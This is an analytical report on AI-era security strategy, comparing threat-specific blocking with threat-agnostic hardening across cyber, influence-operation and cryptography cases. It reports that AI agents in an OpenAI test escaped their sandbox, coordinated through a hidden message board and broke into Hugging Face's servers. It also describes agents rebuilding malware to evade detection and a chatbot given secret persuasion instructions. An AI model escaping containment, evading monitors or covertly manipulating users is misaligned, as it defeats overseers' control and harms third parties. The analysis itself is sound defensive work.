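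Verified code can make isolation stronger. In 2015, the American defense research agency DARPA hired hackers to attack an unmanned helicopter built around the verified seL4 kernel and gave them control of its camera computer. After six weeks, they hadn't reached the flight controls. Isolation is less reliable when people configure it badly or leave a connection open. Moody's cites cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain AI agents during testing.

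The last of these defenses, phishing-resistant login, keeps people from giving attackers a login they can reuse. If someone types a password or a texted code into a fake website, the attacker can use it on the real one. With phishing-resistant login, the user's phone or security key instead signs a message that is valid only for the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing useful. Google reported in 2019 that texted codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks on its users' accounts, while security keys stopped all of them. This protection doesn't depend on how well the phishing email is written, so it should work equally well against AI-written emails.

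### Malware that rebuilds itself

Security products often recognize malware by its signature, a distinctive feature of a previously seen program. Each new signature used to slow attackers down, because they had to rewrite their tools by hand. Anthropic describes how a group it calls GTG-20006 automated this work. The group appears to conduct espionage for Russia, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that link it to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organizations, including drone makers and government and military bodies in Ukraine and other European countries.

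The group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware. If one could, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the malware until no product recognized it. People still chose the targets and adjusted the process. Some of the malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving new signatures.

The share of time that the attackers have undetected tools is

time until detection ÷ (time until detection + time to rebuild)

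Suppose defenders need ten days to recognize each new version of the attackers' tools. If the attackers then take 20 days to rebuild them by hand, they have working tools a third of the time. If AI agents rebuild them in one day, the share rises to 91%. Cutting the defenders' time to five days would reduce it only to 83%, so producing signatures faster barely helps.

Anthropic says that attackers can outpace defenders this way "at least in theory", but it doesn't report how often rebuilt malware got past defenses on victims' machines. Astra was no better than Sol at Irregular's evasion tasks, so progress in finding flaws doesn't necessarily make attackers harder to detect. Still, the case is good evidence against relying on a list of known malware, which can miss new malware much as a list of known pathogens can miss a new pathogen. A computer that runs only approved programs can block malware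 without recognizing it.

GTG-20006 also bypassed phishing-resistant login. It mainly got in through device-code phishing, in which the victim logs in on the real site and unknowingly approves access for the attacker's device. This works even when the victim's security key functions as intended. In a separate operation, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, the digital passes a service issues after someone logs in. Organizations can reduce these risks by disabling sign-in methods they don't need and making tokens expire sooner.

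### Who gains more from AI

People who expect defenders to win can point to fuzzers, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a powerful attack tool that became mainly defensive. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between AI agents in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained entry in 28.3% of cases. But the defenders' advantage was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. Real defenders have to do both, so the contests look closer to a draw.

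Real-world attacks have increased less than test scores might suggest. AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, and Christiaan Beek, who leads its intelligence team, says exploitation hasn't risen as sharply as the discovery of flaws. Investigators can't always tell when an attacker used AI, so the true share may be higher. Moody's attributes the absence of large autonomous campaigns partly to the cost of computing and limited access to the best models, so it expects that absence to be temporary.

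Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now, and Bengio and colleagues give a reason it could persist. A hospital can't install an AI tool that might shut down a ward, and there are no standard methods for checking that such tools are reliable. An attacker whose tool fails can try another target. But *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that, in the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI can improve security overall if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do.

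Many organizations can't adopt AI defenses that fast. *Sovereign by necessity* cites research on "trailing-edge" organizations, which have few resources and run old systems. They face attackers with better tools but can't use AI defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, largely agree with their critics on this point. They include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the under-defended systems that AI will put at real risk.

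Defenders can gain overall even as these organizations fare worse. Suppose attackers break into 5% of 1,000 organizations each year, or 50. AI then cuts the rate to 1% at the 900 with good security teams but raises it to 30% at the 100 without them. Total break-ins fall to 39, but those at the 100 weakest organizations rise from 5 to 30. If those 100 are hospitals and water companies, expected deaths could rise even though there are fewer break-ins.

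Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a plan to put Mythos inside security products that organizations already use, which could help those with nobody to run the model. They would receive a suggested patch or an alert but never control the model directly, which also makes misuse harder. In October, Anthropic reorganized its defender programs into three levels of access, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. But someone still has to approve and install each patch.

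Defenses that remove whole classes of flaws may therefore be most valuable to the organizations least able to build them. If a manufacturer writes the software for a new heart monitor in Rust and isolates it from the rest of the network, the hospital gets the protection without hiring anyone. But the hospital has to buy the new monitor, and it may keep the old one for another ten years. Until then, it has to rely on the slower work of patching its devices and disconnecting the ones it can't patch.

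### Three numbers to watch

Time to patch would be more informative if researchers compared it with how quickly attackers exploit flaws. For each exploited flaw, researchers could record what share of vulnerable machines still lacked the fix on the day of the first known attack. Publishing separate figures for hospitals, schools and utilities would show whether help was reaching them. If the share fell while the number of reported flaws kept rising, repair would be keeping up with discovery.

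The second number is the share of critical code written in memory-safe languages. Researchers should give more weight to code that is exposed to the internet or has wide control over a machine, because a small C library that reads every incoming message may be more dangerous than a million lines that no outsider can reach. If this share rose and serious break-ins didn't fall, attackers would probably have switched to stolen logins and other kinds of flaw.

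Yearly losses are the most important measure, but existing totals mix very different crimes. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, mostly from fraud such as fake investments, which doesn't necessarily involve breaking into software. A useful yearly total would count only break-ins and be broken down by how the attackers got in, whether a fix was available, and what kind of organization they hit. If losses fell at large companies but rose at hospitals, that would be strong evidence that the shortage is of staff and equipment rather than of AI that can find flaws.

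## Which strategy suits AI-run influence operations?

Software defenders can usually agree on what counts as a flaw, but an influence operation consists mostly of ordinary speech. The deception is about who is speaking and how many of the speakers are real. In one case Anthropic describes, a single operator had Claude write Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50, meant to look like spontaneous comments from the public. The operator also used the same template to advertise retail brands. A filter that caught the political tweets would also catch tweets by honest campaigners.

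The harm also builds up slowly. A campaign might need months to swing a close election or convince citizens that no news source is honest, which gives companies and journalists time to expose it before it does much damage. But exposing election interference after the vote is usually too late, because governments seldom repeat an election because voters were misled.

### Nine operations that used Claude

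Models rarely refuse to argue a political case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four chatbots were asked to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage, and they agreed in 100% of conversations. Refusing would have been hard to justify, since a student preparing for a debate might make the same request and a model can't detect how its answer will be used.

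Claude refused some of the worst requests in the nine influence operations covered by Anthropic's September report. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. Operators building a platform aimed at Malaysian voters negotiated milder wording after refusals, then kept building the platform. The refusals blocked some dangerous material but didn't stop either campaign.

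Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | What the operators made | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan domestic politics | Tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
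| Exiled Iranian opposition | A copy of a real activist, plus networks of Instagram accounts | 2 |
| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | At least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, personas and posts in several languages | 3 |
| Operation linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghostwritten UN testimony | 3 |
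| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | 4 |
| Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

These operations evidently found it harder to reach an audience than to write the material. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. AI made writing cheaper for the operations with the widest genuine audiences, but they already had listeners and radio or television stations to carry their content.

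These ratings may understate the danger. Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience, it can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, and it may have missed the most careful operators. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, though no outsider has verified that count.

Bans suit this domain better than refusals because an investigator can look for coordination without judging any single message. The French agency's sites looked independent, but they shared hosting that led back to one operator, and on one day they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and sent requests from a program called "fake_news_3.py". An AI company may also see an operation while people are still building it, whereas a social media company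 usually sees it once the posts are circulating.

Sharing intelligence helps because operators move between services. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service. A group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner provided the lead in the Central African case. Anthropic also sent platforms lists of sites and accounts to check. None of this helps much against an operator who runs an open-weight model and buys fake accounts elsewhere, and a state broadcaster that is banned loses only a writing assistant.

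### One long conversation or eight weeks of hints

Experiments on persuasion are much more alarming than those ratings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate a political statement from 0 to 100, chat about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. Some chatted with an AI and others with one of 56 elite debaters, who had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

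The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior as well as opinions. In a fundraising test by Hackenburg and colleagues, each person could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

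Among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. It also found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, and most of the operations in Anthropic's report produced fixed messages.

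All these experiments paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people aren't paid to have it. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

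| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of the policy | 1 point | 21 points |

Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that steered users toward economic topics. Those who did encounter it changed their views far less than people who had the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

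This is the best evidence so far on everyday use, but the study tested a deliberately restrained instruction on one issue, and participants knew they were being studied. The one-point estimate is also uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

A small effect can matter if enough people are exposed. An outside group that drew 10,000 voters into long conversations and shifted 21% of them would gain 2,100 supporters, many of whom would later return to their earlier views. A company that gave hidden instructions to a chatbot with 10 million users would gain 100,000 supporters from a shift of one percentage point. Safeguards inside the model would not protect against this, because the company controls them. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political.

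Research on an older operation also found little effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' survey answers with their exposure to Russian government-linked accounts on Twitter before the 2016 election. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. But those accounts couldn't hold a well-informed conversation with every reader, so the result is weaker evidence of what an operation could do now.

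### Persuasion in company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025 and left it off the new list of dangers needing more research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion seldom meets OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

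OpenAI took up harmful manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 because the EU's code of practice covers it. The framework sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, according to its text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is in tension with that commitment.

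Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and says it has tested Gemini 3 Pro for this capability.

OpenAI has the better argument about release decisions. Persuasiveness tests measure what happens once a conversation starts, but most of the operations that failed did so because they didn't find an audience. Election officials can still use these tests to learn what they may soon face, and the tests cost little compared with a biology trial.

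### Warnings and context notes

Prebunking means teaching people how manipulation works before they meet it. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that weak versions of an argument could build resistance to stronger ones, much as a vaccine builds resistance to a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments, which found that the protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover. If that finding holds, prebunking is threat-agnostic in the strict sense.

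Prebunking appears to have modest effects in ordinary use. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short prebunking videos as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5% better at recognizing a manipulation technique when asked within a day.

A warning just before a conversation helps more. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable benefit, so a defender needn't know the attacker's aim. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive, so warning people about an intent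 to persuade may protect them more than disclosing the use of AI.

Someone else has to give the warning, because an operator who pretends to be human won't. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether warnings make people resist accurate information. This is a real risk, since a 2023 reanalysis of prebunking games by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players became more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true from false.

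Context notes respond to particular posts. On X, volunteers propose notes, which appear only if people who usually disagree with one another rate them helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research in which reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), based on 40,078 posts, also found that notes slow the spread. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points to one team that first reported a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

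Delay probably explains some of the disagreement. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that for misleading health posts, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to arrive, and the verdict on it took another 7.2. If half of a post's remaining reposts happen every six hours, only 13% are still to come after 17.6 hours, so a note that halves them prevents about 6.5% of the total. But 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one displayed. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction is about 0.6%.

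Faster notes would help, and AI could draft them. Notes cost little, but they depend on volunteers whom an operation might imitate or outnumber. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examines the influence that a few very active contributors already have. Notes also don't seem to deter the users they correct from posting misleading content again. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared these users' posts in the four weeks before and after a correction and found no detectable reduction.

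### Signed media and proof of personhood

Content provenance helps honest people prove where a picture or video came from. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how the file was made and signs it cryptographically, so later tampering breaks the signature. Provenance can't show that a signed picture is fair or that an unsigned one is fake, and it does little for text, since anyone can retype a sentence.

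Provenance records put truthful people without the right equipment at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people media with these records. The records often made them doubt deceptive items, as intended, but some people also disbelieved honest media when its record was incomplete or invalid. A protester with an old phone would face the same suspicion, and one with a new phone might not want a record that could help the police identify who filmed the video.

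Proof of personhood targets fake accounts directly. Before giving someone a credential, an issuer checks, perhaps with a passport or an iris scan, that they are a real person who doesn't already have one. The person's device can then prove to a website that it holds a credential without revealing whose it is. The Malaysian platform would have needed about 1,000 credentials for its fake accounts. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, the total would be $20,000, a serious cost for a small marketing firm but almost nothing for a government.

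This defense has the least trial evidence of the four and harms privacy the most. If the issuer keeps records that platforms or police can match to accounts, anonymous speech is no longer safe. Anthropic's report describes several governments using Claude to profile dissidents, and they would want such records. People without documents could be shut out of online discussion altogether. A platform could reduce these harms by making the credential optional and showing readers how many of a post's supporters have one.

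### Distrust and fake crowds

Some people expect the public to adapt without much help. The essay *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that once AI can fake anything, people will stop believing pictures from unknown sources, just as they already discount clever arguments from strangers, and that rival AIs will argue back and expose one another's tricks. On this view, most of the damage comes from the burden of being careful.

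That drawback could be serious. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that soldiers fired on a crowd, then sees a video of it. If such a video is 50 times as likely to exist when the shooting happened as when it didn't, the viewer should now be about 85% confident. If fakes become so common that the ratio falls to 2, the viewer should be only about 18% confident. Viewers become harder to fool, but a witness who films a real shooting will convince far fewer people. The essay accepts this and expects people to go back to relying on established news organizations, at least until signing technology matures.

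*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat from networks of AI agents that work together and imitate how people influence one another. Distrust of strangers may not prevent this. The essay on adaptation says that people rely on friends, experts and what others around them seem to believe, and a swarm could fake the last of these. In the exiled Iranian opposition's operation, Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copied his style, and held live conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to someone they knew.

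Swarms of this kind are still mostly a future threat. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that their components, such as memory and consistent personas, are already appearing, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. The Iranian operation had agents with long-term memory, but a human committee still approved content.

The argument for adaptation is stronger for pictures and videos than for fake crowds. People can learn a simple rule about pictures and videos, but fake crowds are hard to notice one account at a time. The essay itself says adaptation could fail if a capability is secret, sudden and available to only a few. Platforms and AI companies can see patterns across accounts that readers can't, so account bans remain valuable even if the public becomes very skeptical.

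### Finding out who was listening

The biggest gap in the evidence is how many real people these operations reach and influence. AI companies know what an operator wrote, and social media companies know who saw it. If they matched those records after each ban and let outside researchers survey the people exposed, we would have a better measure of impact than a six-point scale. Comparing operations that companies caught early with those they caught late would also give a rough idea of what bans prevent.

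A larger version of the eight-week experiment could test hidden persuasion during an election. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point shift on a question that divides people evenly. Asking for participants' views beforehand would reduce that number. The study would need a major chatbot company's cooperation and a topic on which a small shift does no harm.

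Researchers testing the general defenses should measure belief in true content as well as false, because a defense that made people reject half of each would look successful in a trial that showed them only false content. Volunteers could use a test social network for several weeks, with some accounts secretly run by AI, while different groups get warnings, faster notes, signed media or a count of verified supporters.

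## How each strategy copes with threats nobody listed

Evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's rule for choosing which capabilities to track, for example, requires a known route to severe harm. A capability that nobody has connected with an attack gets no test, no threshold and no safeguard designed for it. This is the main argument for threat-agnostic defenses, which depend much less on foresight.

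The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to continually searching for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". Such a search can add threats to the list, but nobody can know how many are still missing.

### A model of coverage

Let *u* be the share of expected harm that comes from unlisted threats. Suppose that blocking prevents a share *b* of the harm from listed threats and does nothing about the rest. Then

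share left by blocking = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*)

Hardening works against a share *c* of all threats, listed or not, and prevents a share *a* of the harm from those:

share left by hardening = 1 − *ac*

With *u* = 0.3, *b* = 0.9, *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8, blocking leaves 0.37 of the harm and hardening leaves 0.52. If the two work independently, using both leaves 0.37 × 0.52, or about 0.19.

Hardening alone does better than blocking alone only when

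*u* > 1 − *ac* ÷ *b*

which here means when *u* is above about 0.47. Unlisted threats could therefore cause almost half of the harm, and a good filter would still beat mediocre hardening. But the threshold depends heavily on how good the filter is. If blocking stopped only 60% of the harm from listed threats, hardening would win once *u* passed 0.2. And even a perfect filter would leave 0.30 of the harm in the first example, because all of that comes from threats it wasn't built to stop.

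All four inputs are guesses. Evaluators have measured how often models refuse test prompts, not what share of harm those refusals prevent. The value of *a* could be far too high. If hardening prevented only 9% of the harm, matching the estimated fall in infections in the Australian care homes, it would leave 0.93. The value of *c* varies by domain. Air cleaning, for instance, does nothing about contaminated food.

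The hardest input to estimate is *u*, because researchers can't count threats that nobody has thought of. They could take threat lists from a few years ago and check how much of the harm from later AI incidents fell outside them. The answer would depend on how broadly they read each entry, since "cyber offense" covers almost any attack on a computer and "finding flaws in software" covers far fewer.

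The figure for using both strategies also depends on the assumption that hardening works equally well against listed and unlisted threats. Together, the two would leave 0.27 instead of 0.19 if the 20% of risk that hardening misses came entirely from unlisted threats, and 0.16 if it came entirely from listed ones. Hardening therefore adds the most to blocking when it works against unlisted threats.

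### When blocked attackers switch

In the model so far, blocked attackers give up. If half of them instead switch to an unlisted attack that does just as much harm, blocking prevents 0.315 of the harm rather than 0.63.

| Assumption | Blocking leaves | Hardening leaves | Both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of risk is unlisted, nobody switches | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 50% of risk is unlisted, nobody switches | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
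| 30% of risk is unlisted, half of blocked attackers switch | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

With the original inputs, hardening alone comes out ahead once about 24% of blocked attackers switch to another kind of attack. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. When Claude refused the reseller's customers, the reseller sent their requests to a competitor's model, but the customers kept working on the same project. That is evidence that people look for another model, but only weak evidence about whether they look for another kind of attack.

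Assuming the second attack would be equally harmful is also pessimistic, since attackers presumably start with the plan they think will work best. If the second attack did half as much harm, blocking would leave 0.53, about the same as hardening.

Hardening can also make attackers switch. Someone who learns that a city has cleaned its indoor air might poison food instead. If half the harm that hardening prevents came back through such switching, hardening would leave 0.76, and blocking would again do better. Substitution therefore favors hardening only if blocked attackers switch more readily than attackers who face a hardened target. They might, because a refusal loses them a few minutes, whereas a failed attack uses up materials and may lead to an arrest. But an attacker who can see a defense in advance can plan around it before spending anything. A lone amateur with one idea probably switches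 less often than a government laboratory under either strategy.

### AI that finds weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing them means switching to a different method.

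The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and didn't identify the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advised people to assume the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older kinds of public-key cryptography. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that when reports of attacks on a common form of RSA circulated in November, no laboratory had publicly demonstrated such an attack.

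OpenAI's published definition of cyber offense covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but doesn't mention breaking encryption. Others had named that danger months earlier. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of codebreaking tests from July, warned that a single break would affect every system built on the same method. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, reports that five models tested on it broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in its first tier and found some apparently new attacks. One of the five was GLM-5.2, which anyone can download.

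The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to seriously weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. They also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that mathematics done by AI might break public-key encryption.

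Naming the danger would not have been enough without repeated testing. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026) reported that every model tested had a 0% success rate against properly implemented modern encryption. Failed tests give only a lower bound on what models can do, and these would have reassured people for a few months at most.

The cryptography findings are weaker evidence for the unlisted-threat argument than they first appear, because both companies found the weaknesses by testing for this ability. The companies have since restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

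Blocking can't keep a mathematical fact secret for long, though, because another company's model can rediscover it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes a similar point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy.

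### Would replaceable cryptography have helped?

Goldwasser wants systems that can change as attacks improve. Engineers call this crypto-agility, which means that an organization knows where it uses each cryptographic method and can replace one without rebuilding everything around it. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the US National Security Agency stressed in December that being able to replace a method matters as much as its strength. This defense is threat-agnostic in the strict sense because it helps whether an AI, a quantum computer or a human mathematician breaks the old method.

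Defenders were lucky that a replacement was ready. Governments and companies had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and the new standards happen to rely on different mathematics from the methods found to have weaknesses. A defense built against one listed threat turned out to help against another. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An executive order this year moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030.

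Replacement does nothing for messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can. Some of an organization's data is at risk if

years the data must stay secret + years until the organization switches > years until attackers can break the old method

Suppose a hospital needs five years to switch and its records must stay secret for 20. Attackers who break the old method within the next 25 years can read some records that are still sensitive. Switching in one year instead of five shortens that period to 21 years, which is better but far from safe. Some equipment can't be updated, and a small water company may not know which cryptography its controllers use.

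The replacement could fail too. On November 30, Anthropic published separate mathematical results on lattices, the structures behind two of the new standards, and said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Goldwasser thinks the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use, and that it doesn't affect methods based on less structured lattices. The results are a reason to keep several replacements available, but they don't justify delaying the move away from the older methods.

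The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the migration was already under way. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems. He also mentioned "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which ordinary ciphers work but public-key encryption is impossible. Agility wouldn't help public-key encryption there, because there would be no secure scheme to switch to. Strangers couldn't agree on a secret key over an open network, so websites would need some other way to set up private connections.

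### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests, though no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work in isolation on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

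Nobody was deliberately using the models to cause harm, so this was not misuse, and refusing malicious customers would not have addressed the cause. Some misuse safeguards might still have helped, because a classifier can check a model's output regardless of who requested it. OpenAI had switched its classifiers off to measure the models' full ability, and says they would have flagged the models' work on the exercises as unsafe. But the exercises were about hacking, so the classifiers would presumably have interrupted well-behaved agents too.

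OpenAI had also listed this danger in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, warning that a model with High cyber capability and the ability to work alone for long periods might bypass the company's sandboxes or monitoring. It had called for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, and used them for many training runs and most internal coding, but not for these tests.

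In the coverage model, this kind of failure lowers *b* instead of raising *u*, but it can remove as much protection as overlooking a threat. If a safeguard that stops 90% of harm operates for only half of the listed risk, *b* falls to 0.45 and blocking leaves 0.69, the same as if half of all blocked attackers switched.

Hugging Face didn't need to know who was responsible to respond to the break-in. It disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model on its own computers to help deal with the breach. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves.

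But hardening had already failed. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through a shared service connected to it. They then got into Hugging Face through unknown flaws in its software. OpenAI is now adding separate layers of isolation so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

### Safeguards that don't need a list

Supporters of blocking can reply that the coverage model treats their strategy unfairly, since some safeguards don't need a named threat. A monitor can look for a user who seems to want to hurt people, or for an agent that leaves its assigned task. If such general safeguards stop a share *g* of the harm from unlisted threats, blocking leaves

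*u*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*)

With the original inputs and *g* = 0.3, that is 0.28 instead of 0.37. Hardening alone would then do better only if unlisted threats made up more than 70% of the risk.

OpenAI's evidence for a high *g* is encouraging but hard to interpret. The company says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognizing the behavior in this incident. If the current monitors include those improvements, the result shows that they can catch a repeat of this incident, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch a threat nobody anticipated.

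An ordinary security tool provides better evidence, because nobody had adjusted it afterwards. On June 27, about two weeks before the breach, it alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, then decided the test didn't need to stop. The general safeguard had detected something nobody expected, but staff didn't recognize how serious it was. A written threat model might have helped them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

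Human attackers can hide their intent, which makes it harder to monitor in one respect. In Anthropic's five biological cases, the conversations didn't show whether the research was for medicine or weapons.

Broad capability tests are another way to find dangers that nobody has listed. An evaluator can give a model hard problems in mathematics, programming or biology without specifying an attack, then ask experts what the results would allow someone to do. These tests are most useful when evaluators share their findings. Because Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses in cryptography to the government, other organizations could start replacing the affected methods sooner, even without knowing the details. But broad tests also carry risks. The Hugging Face breach happened because OpenAI was testing highly capable models with many of their safeguards off.

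### What hardening misses

Hardening does not require a list of attacks, but somebody still has to decide which targets and routes to protect. For example, writing a program in a memory-safe language does not protect it against a mathematical weakness in its cipher.

| Problem | Effect on blocking | Effect on hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the attack | Only general safeguards can catch it | Works if the attack takes a protected route |
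| The attacker runs an open-weight model | Company filters and bans no longer apply | Works as before |
| People knew of the danger but didn't finish the work | Safeguards are missing where the model runs | Targets remain exposed |
| One failure removes many protections | Someone steals the model's weights | Someone breaks cryptography that many defenses share |

The last problem is easy to overlook because the defenses look separate, but they all depend on digital signatures. Computers use signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker, and security keys and C2PA cameras use them too. If an attacker could forge those signatures, software patches, phishing-resistant logins and signed media could all become unreliable at once. The attacker might also disguise malware as the update meant to fix the problem.

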